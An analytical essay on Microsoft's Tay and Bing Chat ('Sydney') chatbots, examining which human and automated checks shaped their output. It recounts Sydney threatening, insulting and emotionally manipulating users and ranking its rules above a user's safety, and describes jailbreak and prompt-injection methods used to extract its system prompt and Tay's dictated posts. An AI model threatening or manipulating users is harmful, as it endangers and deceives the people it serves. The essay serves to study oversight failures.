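# Tay and Bing's Sydney: what two chatbot failures show about human checking of AI output

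## What were Tay and Sydney, and what would human gatekeeping have meant?

Tay and Sydney were chatbots, programs that converse with people in writing. Microsoft released them seven years apart, and both soon sent users messages that the company had not intended.

Microsoft launched Tay as a Twitter account on March 23, 2016. It gave the chatbot the persona of a young American woman, aimed it at people aged 18 to 24, and designed it to learn from the users who talked to it. Tay posted racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

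On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users on the website of its search engine, Bing. The chatbot combined the search engine with a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplied the model, which Microsoft described at launch as more powerful than ChatGPT and customized for search. The chatbot sometimes called itself "Sydney", an internal code name. In some conversations it threatened, insulted and tried to manipulate users, and after ten days Microsoft strictly limited the length of conversations.

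The two episodes are relevant to the claim that chatbots behave well only because people constantly moderate them. But "moderation" can refer to several different processes. Some happen months before a user types anything, some happen after the user has read the reply, and some involve no person.

### Where a check can sit

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that his neighbor Dana blocks his gate with her car every morning, and asks it to write a post for the street's group chat that will turn everyone against her.

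The earliest influence on the reply is training-time feedback, the human ratings or example answers that developers use to shape a model before they release it. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Developers pre-train a model to predict the next word across a large body of internet text, then fine-tune it on a narrower dataset, for which human reviewers follow written guidelines and rate possible outputs for a range of example inputs. In use, the model generalizes from those ratings to messages no reviewer has seen, such as the one about Dana. A reviewer may, for example, have seen a request for a cruel letter and scored a firm, civil version above a vicious one.

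When that message arrives, the software places the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions used in every conversation, in front of it. Microsoft called Bing's the metaprompt. A system prompt might contain a line such as "do not insult private individuals." The model processes the instructions and the user's message together as text, so the line makes an insulting reply less likely but cannot block one.

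An automated filter is software that blocks, replaces or deletes messages without a person deciding. It can act on what the user sends, what the model produces, or both. The simplest filter is a word list, which would not flag the request about Dana. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories such as acceptable and harmful, might well label the request as harassment. The software could then send a stock refusal, or it could steer the model's answer instead. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by the chatbot's developer, Anthropic, explains that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the software can do this by adding instructions to the system prompt. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer entirely.

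Suppose the request gets through, and the model drafts a post calling Dana a parasite who has never cared about anyone on the street. A word list applied to the output would probably pass the post, since "parasite" is an ordinary word, but a classifier might block it.

In a system with human gatekeeping, a person would next read the draft and approve it before the user or the public saw it. Of the checks described here, only this one has a person read the specific output before it is released.

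Live monitoring is weaker because people can watch the system and intervene, but messages go out without their approval. An engineer might notice that harassment warnings have doubled since lunch, open a few conversations and switch the feature off. By then the post about Dana is already on the user's screen and may be in the group chat.

The last stage is after-the-fact review, in which people read some conversations or posts and may delete content, ban users or file reports. For example, Dana complains, an employee reads the exchange, and the user loses his account. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a real case, in which staff audit the company's automated systems and decide edge cases that need closer scrutiny. Reviewers' findings can also inform the training of a later model.

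This last check depends on where the chatbot is used. A reply on Twitter is public, so strangers can report it and the company can delete it, although someone may have copied it first. A reply in a private chat window has one reader, and if that reader doesn't report it, the company has to find the exchange some other way.

### Human gatekeeping in practice

Facebook used human gatekeeping in M, an assistant it began testing inside its Messenger app in 2015. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant 'M' isn't actually a robot* reported Facebook's confirmation that people monitored every M exchange from start to finish, which leaves open whether anyone approved a reply before it went out. But Kantrowitz's *Facebook’s AI Assistant M Is Helpful* reports that, for the most part, artificial intelligence suggested M's responses and a human then approved them.

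The result was very cautious. Kantrowitz asked M whether murder was wrong, whether it would kill Hitler as a baby and whether it would prevent genocide. Each time, he got the same sentence saying that M was not sure how to answer. This looks like a stock phrase, but a user cannot tell from the reply whether software proposed it, a trainer picked it, or both. The same problem arises whenever someone tries to work out who was checking a chatbot's messages from the messages alone.

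M was also expensive to staff. Facebook employed "a few dozen" trainers for a service then open to a few hundred people, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. Fortune (2015) judged that this approach would not scale to Messenger's 700 million users.

More recently, some hospitals have tried language models that draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician then reads and sends. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, and the time savings were inconsistent. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends allowing drafting only in a supervised study where a clinician reviews and edits every message before release.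 Because these gatekeepers do a good deal of rewriting, a sensible message in a patient's inbox is poor evidence about the model that drafted it.

Human gatekeeping of Tay would have meant a Microsoft employee reading each tweet before it appeared. Many decisions would have been easy, since a racist slogan is recognizable on its own. Bing Chat would have been harder to check, because a sentence that looks harmless in isolation can be manipulative as the fortieth message in a conversation. The gatekeeper would have needed to read the earlier messages, in an exchange the user might have thought private, while the user waited for an answer.

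### Four explanations of good behavior

If a chatbot handles a million requests like the one about Dana and causes no trouble, there are four possible explanations. People might constantly moderate it, by approving its messages or by watching closely enough to step in. Software might filter out the bad messages. The model might have a trained disposition, meaning that its training makes it tend to behave this way without any outside check. The last and most demanding explanation is that it has aligned goals, meaning that it pursues what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is observing.

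All of these fit the record as long as every check is working. They come apart when something is missing.

| Why the chatbot behaves well | People stop checking | Filters are off or miss something | The situation is unfamiliar, or nobody is observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People constantly moderate it | Bad messages reach users almost at once | Little change while people are still checking | Bad messages reach users wherever no person looks |
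| Software filters it | Little change | Bad messages reach users | Wording that the filter does not recognize gets through |
| Trained disposition | Little change | Little change in ordinary conversations | Behavior may break down |
| Aligned goals | Little change | Little change | Good intentions hold, though the model can still make mistakes |

The failures should also differ. If people check the output, quality should depend on staffing, with more trouble at night or when traffic suddenly grows. If a word list filters it, a misspelled insult will pass, while a harmless sentence containing a forbidden word will trigger a canned reply. If the behavior comes from training, failures should cluster in conversations unlike the examples that reviewers rated, such as very long or hostile ones. OpenAI conceded in February 2023 that fine-tuning sometimes fell short of its intent, and that ChatGPT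 wrongly refused some requests and answered others it should have refused.

Developers can look for some of this before release. Anthropic tests new models on clear violations of its usage policy, ambiguous cases and extended conversations, partly to learn whether training holds up under pressure. These tests are most relevant to trained disposition.

Telling a trained disposition from aligned goals is much harder, and the word "aligning" can blur the difference. In *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI called learning from human feedback its main technique for "aligning" its deployed models, and said the resulting models were trained to follow human intent. Its evidence included people's preference for InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned in this way, over a pre-trained model 100 times larger. This is good evidence that feedback changes how a model tends to answer, but much weaker evidence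 about what the model pursues, because people were judging its answers. Any test also involves observing the model, and whether its goals are aligned depends partly on what it does when unobserved.

A chatbot's good behavior can have more than one explanation. A model may be disposed to behave well in ordinary conversation and depend on a filter for the rest, with a few employees reading complaints. The claim that chatbots behave well *only* because people constantly moderate them is therefore a strong one, since it requires that the training and filters contribute almost nothing on their own.

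### Labeling before release and checking in use

Much of the confusion about human moderation comes from true reports of human labor. Seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported in TIME that OpenAI had paid for the labeling of violent, hateful and sexually abusive text. Perrigo did not report that workers in Nairobi were reading ChatGPT's answers and catching the bad ones, though readers can easily come away with that impression.

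Beginning in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. Around three dozen people, in three teams, read and labeled them. Perrigo reported that they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. Employees told him they were expected to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama said the number was 70. All four workers he interviewed said the material had caused them lasting mental harm.

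The labels served as training examples for a classifier. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work also helped it remove toxic text from training data. The labeling mainly produced an automated filter, so it differed somewhat from the work of reviewers who rate a model's possible answers, whose judgments shape the model itself.

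Sama's workers could not have been gatekeepers for ChatGPT. Sama canceled the work in February 2022 and delivered its last batch of labels in March, about eight months before ChatGPT's release, so nobody there could have approved, watched or deleted its answers to the public under those contracts. The filter went into service without them. If they had been gatekeepers, OpenAI would have had to either hold back every message or send it out unread after they left.

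The two are easy to mix up. Sama did both kinds of work. It also held a $3.9 million contract to moderate content for Facebook, where its employees viewed images and videos of executions and child abuse. The two jobs involved similar material and pay. Reviewers can also give feedback after a model is released. OpenAI described an ongoing relationship with its reviewers, including weekly meetings, through which it kept improving the model.

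However, ratings that reviewers give after a release reach users through further training, not through someone intervening in a conversation. AVID's *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 2* explains that developers finish fine-tuning a model before they deploy it, and that the model behind Bing or ChatGPT does not update in real time as a user talks to it. Tay was different because Microsoft built it to learn from its conversations.

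A worker who marked a passage as hateful in December 2021 may help a filter catch the draft post about Dana a year or more later, but that worker will never know if the filter misses it.

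## What did Tay publish, and who or what was checking it?

Microsoft tested Tay before launch and gave it some filters, and people at the company were deleting its posts by the next morning. However, nothing suggests that anyone approved the posts before the public saw them.

### From launch to shutdown

Tay answered users on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Most of the evidence comes from Twitter, where anyone could read the replies. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, by the count in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), or about 100 a minute. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) puts the account's total at about 93,000 at the end of April. Deletions may explain part of the difference.

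Journalists updated their reports as the story developed, so some events have clock times. The two update times from The Verge (2016) are in Eastern Time.

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 23, morning | Tay posts its first tweet, a greeting to the world | Neff and Nagy |
| March 24, just past midnight | Tay posts its last tweet of the run, saying that it needs sleep | The Verge |
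| March 24, by 6:50 a.m. | The Verge adds that Microsoft has been deleting offensive tweets | The Verge |
| March 24, morning | Microsoft deletes another tweet while a reporter is writing about it | The Washington Post |
| March 24, by 10:52 a.m. | The Verge adds a statement from Microsoft, which says it is "making some adjustments" | The Verge |
| March 25 | Microsoft apologizes | The Washington Post |

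Tay launched at around eight in the morning, if we count back 16 hours from its last tweet. The start of the trouble is harder to date. Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, posted a screenshot overnight of Tay insulting Quinn at another user's prompting. Quinn wrote that people had needed only hours to ruin the bot.

### How the offensive posts came about

Many of the worst posts came from a command: when a user wrote "repeat after me" followed by some text, Tay posted the text. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* described one exchange in which a user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then switched to the repeat command, and Tay posted what it was given. Apparently something in the system steered Tay away from the subject when a user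 asked for its opinion, but not when a user dictated the words.

Neff and Nagy report that Tay also repeated a well-known white supremacist slogan on request. The slogan contains no vulgar words, so a filter that looked only for vulgarity would have let it through.

Users could also use photos to get offensive messages out of Tay. Tay could circle a face in a picture that a user sent and write a message over it, and users sent it a picture of Hitler. A caption that would be a harmless joke on a friend's selfie becomes praise when the face is Hitler's, and software that checks only the caption's words cannot distinguish the two cases.

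Tay also posted offensive replies that were neither echoes nor captions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it "was made up." Another user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. MIT Technology Review described a third case. Its writer was joking with another user about whether Tay could summarize an encyclopedia entry, and mentioned two pop singers. Tay replied to both users with a sexually violent remark about one of the singers, though neither user had tried to provoke it.

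Such replies were probably not opinions. New America argues that headlines calling Tay a neo-Nazi credited it with a more coherent ideology than it had. On this account, Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and draw associations from its training material and later conversations, but it had no understanding of the event or of what denying it means. The Washington Post found a conversation in which Tay posted two completely different opinions of the same celebrity, which fits this description better than a set of beliefs.

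### Did Tay learn to be racist within hours?

In the best-known version of the story, Twitter users taught Tay to be racist in less than a day. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Tay first repeated what trolls wrote to it and soon produced similar things without anyone goading it. BuzzFeed News likewise wrote that Tay had absorbed hate speech as part of its learning process.

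Other reports gave more weight to copying. Zeus News (2016) reproduced a passage from The Verge that compared Tay to a "robot parrot with an internet connection," but Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) noted that users had dictated only some of the offensive posts.

A third explanation comes from Smerity, a machine learning blogger, who argued that the training data was already toxic before Tay's release, and that many of the worst tweets came from this older material. Neff and Nagy describe Tay as storing past conversations, searching them and ranking possible answers. Such a system can answer an innocent question with an ugly sentence that a stranger wrote years ago.

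Part of the disagreement comes from the word "learn." Microsoft mostly described Tay as adapting to individual users. Snopes (2016) quotes Tay's website as saying that chatting made Tay smarter "so the experience can be more personalized for you." Fortune (2016) reported at launch that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Walker (2016) quotes one of Tay's developers, who also spoke of it getting smarter in how it "can speak to you." If Tay learned only in this way, a troll could have trained it to be vile to the troll, but not to a stranger. A group of trolls could have changed Tay's replies to everyone only if Microsoft let one user's messages affect its replies to others.

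With the full log of conversations, an investigator could settle much of this. They would match each offensive tweet with the message it answered and set aside those that followed a repeat command. They would then search for the phrases in the remaining tweets, both in the data Microsoft had collected before launch and in the messages users sent on the day. A phrase already in the older data would support Smerity. A phrase that first appeared in a user's message, and that Tay later used with other people, would be good evidence of learning within hours.

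Comparing how saved copies of Tay from the morning and from midnight answer the same questions would be more informative than counting offensive replies hour by hour. The count could have risen simply because more people were asking about Hitler.

Microsoft may have been able to run these tests, but outsiders could not, because the company described the training material only as "public data" and had hidden Tay's tweets from public view by March 31. Leith (2016), in *Leith on life*, thought the tweets were so valuable that Microsoft owed it to the world to put Tay back online. Darius Kazemi, who makes bots, suggested in a conversation published by Autostraddle that Tay could have attached a note to its posts explaining where it had learned each phrase. Such notes would have answered the question as the posts appeared.

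Going by the public evidence, users dictated many of Tay's worst posts. The unprompted ones could have come from what Tay learned that day or from bad training data, so no one outside Microsoft can show that Twitter turned Tay racist.

Which check failed depends on where the posts came from. Microsoft could have prevented the dictated posts by removing one command, without anyone monitoring Tay. If the training data was the problem, the failure happened before launch, when the team prepared that data. Microsoft needed to check users' messages as well as Tay's posts only if Tay learned from strangers after launch.

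### The checks that Microsoft built in

Microsoft did prepare for abuse. Its website said that the team had cleaned and filtered the public data used to build Tay (Hobson, 2016). Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, later wrote that the company had implemented "a lot of filtering," run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He added that the stress tests were meant to make interacting with Tay a positive experience. Testers with that goal might easily spend their time on awkward or boring conversations and never try to make the bot praise Hitler.

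Reports at the time disagreed about whether Tay had any filters. Business Insider considered it clear that the developers had not restricted which words Tay could use. But sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, which agrees with Lee's account. Both reports could be partly right. Microsoft later deleted a tweet that called for genocide and contained a racial slur, so any filters Tay had did not block the slur in that post. A user appears to have dictated the tweet, so the filters may have covered the replies that Tay composed but not the text it repeated. The list of banned words may also have been too short. Microsoft has not explained the failure.

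Tay also had prepared answers for certain topics. New America gives the example of questions about the death of Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. This filter was automated, although people had written the answers.

Prepared answers work only for topics that someone has thought of. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst quoted by MIT Technology Review, said that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide," or given a canned reply, and should not have been able to repeat users' comments. Both measures were available in 2016 and would have stopped some of the most notorious posts. They would not have stopped the reply about Ricky Gervais unless the word list also included Hitler, and they would have done very little about the photo captions. Allison Parrish, another bot maker in the Autostraddle conversation,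 argued that the harm depended on who was posting, where, and to whom, so bad words were not really the problem.

Finally, Tay had an editorial staff. Microsoft said on the website that it had built Tay using artificial intelligence and "editorial developed by a staff including improvisational comedians." The comedians supplied jokes and lines for Tay to draw on. Their work shaped Tay's messages in advance, but it isn't evidence that any of the staff read the 96,000 tweets as they went out.

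### Signs of people stepping in

The deletions are the clearest sign of human involvement. The Washington Post reported that Microsoft spent hours deleting Tay's worst tweets. The reply about Ricky Gervais disappeared on the morning of March 24, while the newspaper was preparing its article. Business Insider found that some offensive tweets were gone but many were still up, which suggests that people were working through a long list.

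The deletions with known times all came in the hours after Tay's last tweet, and DW, the German broadcaster, wrote that Microsoft deleted tweets when it deactivated Tay. The Washington Post did not say when the hours of deleting began. Some deletions may well have happened earlier in the day, but the ones with known times were reviews after the fact, so they cannot show that anybody was watching while Tay was still posting.

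Microsoft's statements also don't make clear when staff noticed the abuse. The company said it became aware of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay "within the first 24 hours of coming online." Tay was publicly active for only about 16 of those hours, so staff could have noticed within a few hours of launch or shortly before they switched it off.

People may have intervened while Tay was running. The best evidence is its replies about Gamergate, an online campaign that began in 2014 and involved extensive harassment of women in the video game industry. On March 23, users tried persistently to get Tay to support the campaign. Tay then began answering questions about it with one of a couple of almost identical messages, which condemned Gamergate and said that all genders are equal. The Washington Post wrote that the team "appears" to have started trying to restore Tay's intended behavior.

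A journalist inferred that Microsoft staff had written or inserted the Gamergate replies during the day, but Microsoft did not say so. The inference is reasonable, since a chatbot that varies its wording elsewhere and suddenly repeats itself on one subject is probably using a script. But Microsoft could have written that script before launch, as it did for Eric Garner, and Tay might have used it only when a question contained the right keyword. System logs could show whether an employee added the replies on the afternoon of March 23, which would be live monitoring.

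Inverse reported that Microsoft was starting to block users who tried to draw inappropriate statements out of Tay. This was a check on people rather than posts, and the report does not establish whether employees or software picked the accounts. After the public tweets stopped, Tay still answered private messages at once, with lines about visiting the engineers for an annual update. Someone presumably wrote those lines for the occasion, but the speed of the replies suggests that software was sending them.

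### Microsoft's account and its critics

Microsoft's explanation changed somewhat over the two days. In an early statement, the company said that "as it learns," Tay gave some inappropriate responses, which reflected how some people were interacting with it. On March 25, Lee apologized on the company's blog and wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this attack, and that it took full responsibility for not anticipating it. He did not specify what the company had overlooked.

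The repeat command is an obvious candidate for Tay's weakness, but Durusau (2016), in *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*, raised a broader one, that Tay did not understand anything it was posting. If that was the weakness, Microsoft could have removed the command and still had a chatbot that would deny the Holocaust when asked the right question.

Some commentators mostly accepted that Tay had been attacked. Segal (2016), writing for the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, mainly blamed the users who manipulated Tay, but conceded that Microsoft should probably have anticipated them. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, was harder on the company. She wrote that it should have known better because the established state of the art was already better than Tay, though she credited it with owning its mistake.

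Quinn did not accept the users' malice as an excuse. Quinn wrote that developers who were not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed, and that their failure harmed people already facing harassment. Caroline Sinders, a designer whose criticism Neff and Nagy quote at length, argued similarly that if a bot can be taught racism, its design is flawed. She thought releasing such a bot on Twitter was a large oversight, given the platform's history of harassment. This criticism holds whichever account of Tay's learning is correct, because Microsoft chose the training data, included the repeat command and picked the platform.

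Neff and Nagy are less interested in blaming one party. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay from different users and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the worst of human behavior, others as a threat that foreshadowed technology out of control. They find neither view satisfying. They argue that Tay's behavior came out of an interaction among its designers, its users, the software and the culture of the platform, and propose the term "symbiotic agency" for this. The concept explains why similar software could behave very differently elsewhere. It is less useful for deciding who should have been checking the tweets, since most of the participants had no power to stop them.

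Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, separate responsibility from accountability. In their view, everyone who interacted with Tay shares some responsibility for how it behaved, and users must answer for their own messages, but only Microsoft must account for Tay's. They also examined 56 news stories about Tay, mainly from outlets widely read in Spain, and found that 40 percent held Twitter users responsible while 17 percent held Microsoft responsible. A third of the stories portrayed the chatbot as the victim, and only 12 percent mentioned the groups its messages had insulted. They conclude that the press had largely adopted Microsoft's account.

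Among the critics, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky come closest to addressing the question of checking, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They argue that all software that changes in response to its users, not just Tay, has Lee's "vulnerability", because its developers cannot be confident about how it will behave after release. In their view, developers should therefore expect surprises, and ignorance of a program's future behavior does not excuse them. They say Microsoft should have controlled what went into Tay and experimented with volunteers first. For learning software that deals with the public in general, they call for outside review, openness about what its developers do not know, and more testing and filtering than ordinary software receives.

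They also say it is unclear how closely Microsoft was monitoring Tay, and whether it acted because of the tweets themselves or the public outcry. They consider human monitoring during the first 24 hours the minimum that professional standards required. They claim it would have kept all of the offensive behavior from the public, and that the attackers would have lost their public platform because they couldn't see whether they had succeeded.

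This claim goes too far if it is about live monitoring. An employee who saw an offensive tweet appear could have deleted it within a minute and disabled the repeat command soon afterward, making the episode much shorter. But the attacker would already have seen the tweet, and probably taken a screenshot. Microsoft would have needed human gatekeeping to keep every such post from the public.

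## What did Bing Chat say as Sydney, and who or what was checking it?

Bing Chat had an automated filter that deleted some of its worst replies, usually after the user had begun to read them. Around the end of February 2023, Microsoft confirmed that employees read some of the messages people sent to the chatbot. Neither check involved a person approving replies before users saw them, and most of the replies that made Sydney famous stayed on the screen.

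Unlike Tay's tweets, these conversations were private, so outsiders know about them only because users published screenshots, recordings or transcripts. Some of these leave out what the user wrote first, which makes them harder to interpret. A chatbot that writes a threat when asked to play a villain has a different problem from one that threatens someone who asked where a film was showing.

### Complaints before the launch

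Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney for more than two years before the launch. A spokeswoman, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the tests began in India in late 2020, using earlier models. According to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), which relayed The Verge's reporting, public tests inside Bing followed in 2021 in a few countries.

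On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted some of Sydney's replies on Microsoft's support forum. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot's misbehavior to its creator, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed." The quoted lines don't show how the quarrel started. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled those people were getting in February 2023.

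According to Semafor, another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered questions there did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue. This was a kind of after-the-fact review, because a Microsoft representative read a report of bad output, but the report apparently went no further.

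Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, later tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." He then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Outsiders had found the old posts by then. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* credits the blogger René Walter and, after him, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University.

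Microsoft seems to have been more worried about accuracy than hostility. Jordi Ribas, the vice president responsible for Bing, described the earlier testing to Associated Press reporter O'Brien in *Is Bing too belligerent?* He said Microsoft had received OpenAI's technology more than a year before, but that it kept producing wrong answers and was still not good enough in November 2022. A team looking for wrong answers can easily overlook insults. O'Brien wrote that it was unclear how much Microsoft knew about the chatbot's aggression.

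Microsoft's late-February post *The new Bing and Edge* gave a different reason for the surprise, saying that long and intricate chat sessions "are not something we would typically find with internal testing." That may well be true, but members of the public in India had already tried the chatbot, and at least one had complained in writing 11 weeks before the launch. The complaints warned Microsoft about Sydney's hostile replies, but we don't know how long the conversations were, so they may not have pointed to long sessions as the cause.

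Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, The New York Times published a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing Chat, in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some of them had included results from an early GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's directors had not known about the missing approval. The episode contributed to their decision to remove Altman as chief executive.

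The board could have delayed the test or asked for changes before release, but its members would not have read the replies that users received. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 wrote the replies Gupta posted, because Microsoft has described the Indian chatbot as using earlier models. In its first response to The New York Times, Microsoft said that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the version released in early 2023. The admission about India therefore doesn't establish that the February launch also lacked approval.

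### Ten days in February

On February 8, the day after the launch, Stanford student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt by using prompt injection, a message that the model treats as new instructions even though it comes from a user. Futurism credits Liu as the first person to make the codename Sydney public.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the same result a day later. He posed as an OpenAI developer and asked for "the full Sydney document" (Willison, *Bing*, 2023). Several people obtained nearly the same rules by different methods, which suggested that the chatbot had not invented them, and Microsoft confirmed on February 14 that they were genuine. Both students were trying to make the chatbot break a rule, but neither got a hostile answer at this point.

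The quarrel about the date began on February 12, when a Reddit user asked where *Avatar* was showing and explained that they meant the new sequel. Bing answered that the film would not come out until December 2022. The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave it as February 12, 2023. It then insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus.

When the user continued to disagree, Bing wrote, "You are wasting my time and yours." It then called the user confused and rude, and offered three ways to make up for this, including apologizing. A button under the message let the user admit to being wrong with one click. The user had contradicted the chatbot several times, but had not insulted it or asked it to play a part. This is probably the clearest case of uninvited hostility in the published conversations. Willison thought the screenshots were genuine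 because they resembled other people's and the user's earlier comments did not look like a prankster's.

On February 14, von Hagen asked Bing about himself, and two versions of its reply are in circulation. In the first, from TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, he asked what the chatbot knew about him after joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them. Bing listed his personal details and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality." It said it did not want to harm him, but did not want him to harm it either.

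In the version that Willison quotes, von Hagen also asked whether it was more important for Bing to protect its rules from him or not to harm him. Bing answered that the rules were more important. It wrote that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The question made a threat likely, since one of the two possible answers put the rules above his safety. He less clearly provoked the reply in TIME. Bing had searched the web before answering and found his tweets about its rules. If anything provoked that reply, it was probably the search results, which von Hagen had not typed into the chat.

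That same evening, the journalist Kevin Roose talked to Bing for two hours. Roose (2023) published the full transcript in The New York Times, in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, so readers can see what came before each reply. He began by asking about the chatbot's name, its rules and what it found stressful. Then he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self," the part of themselves that people hide from others. Bing answered that it didn't think it had anything to hide, though it might have a shadow self after all. When Roose asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible," it produced a list of wishes that included "I want to be alive."

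This reply was close to what Roose had asked for, and so was Bing's first hostile one. After Bing asked to change the subject, Roose urged it, "as a friend," to keep going with its destructive fantasies. Bing called him pushy and manipulative, and soon told him to go away.

The declaration of love is different because Roose had not asked for a romance, although he had made the conversation personal. When the chatbot asked whether he trusted and liked it, he said he did. It then offered to tell him a secret, and he accepted. It said that it was really Sydney and was in love with him. Roose spent much of what followed trying to end the romance. When he said that he was happily married, Bing told him that he wasn't. When he asked about films and programming languages, it worked declarations of love into both answers. It gave him sensible advice about handles and tines when he asked for help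 buying a rake, but two messages later it was asking for his love again.

On February 15, O'Brien questioned the chatbot about its mistakes. It complained about earlier news coverage, denied the errors and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it became more hostile, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. It also insulted his height, face and teeth. O'Brien was a critical user, but it is normal to ask a search engine about its errors, and nothing in his account suggests that he asked for insults.

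The next day, in response to a request for comment, Bing wrote that it did not recall speaking to the Associated Press and that comparing someone to Hitler sounded "very extreme and unlikely." The chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so this denial was worthless as evidence. Its other statements about its own history need the same caution, including its claim, mentioned by TIME, that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams.

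On February 16, Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording of another conversation, in which the chatbot wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," among other threats. Lazar's tweet, reproduced by My Modern Met, said the chatbot had threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Roose. Lazar had probably brought up Roose's conversation, but neither TIME nor My Modern Met includes his earlier messages, so it is hard to judge how much he prompted the threats.

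Other users had openly asked for hostility. Bing told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that it did not want revenge on von Hagen. Thompson then asked it to pretend that it was Sydney, that its rules did not apply, and that it did want revenge. Futurism reports that he also got it to create an alter ego called "Venom" and asked Venom for ways to teach Liu a lesson. These replies show that users could get the chatbot to break its rules, but they are poor evidence that it would threaten someone who had not asked it to.

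This stage ended on February 17, when Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

### Replies that disappeared

Roose's transcript contains three replies that disappeared after Bing wrote them. When he asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy, Bing wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. A message then replaced the list, saying that Bing did not know how to discuss the topic and that Roose could learn more on bing.com. The second reply described engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. The third explained how Bing might persuade bank employees to give up customers' data.

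Roose attributed the deletions to Microsoft's safety filter. The three replacement sentences support him, since each contained an apology, a claim not to know enough about the subject and a referral to bing.com, in slightly different words. When Thompson asked for a revenge plan, the chatbot wrote several paragraphs that vanished before he could take a screenshot, and he received almost the same sentence in their place. O'Brien saw a toxic answer disappear within seconds, followed by a "fun fact" about a breakfast cereal mascot. Lazar's recording also shows the chatbot's threats being deleted.

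It is very unlikely that people were deleting the messages. An employee would have had to follow each conversation as it happened, delete the message within seconds, and choose from the same few apologies every time. An automated filter could do this easily.

However, the filter acted too late to keep the text from users. Roose had read enough of the first list to call it "very interesting" and ask for it back. The filter was probably late because Bing displayed its answers as the model produced them, and a classifier might not detect harm until several lines into a reply. Microsoft could have held back each answer until the filter had checked all of it, but users would then have waited longer to see any text.

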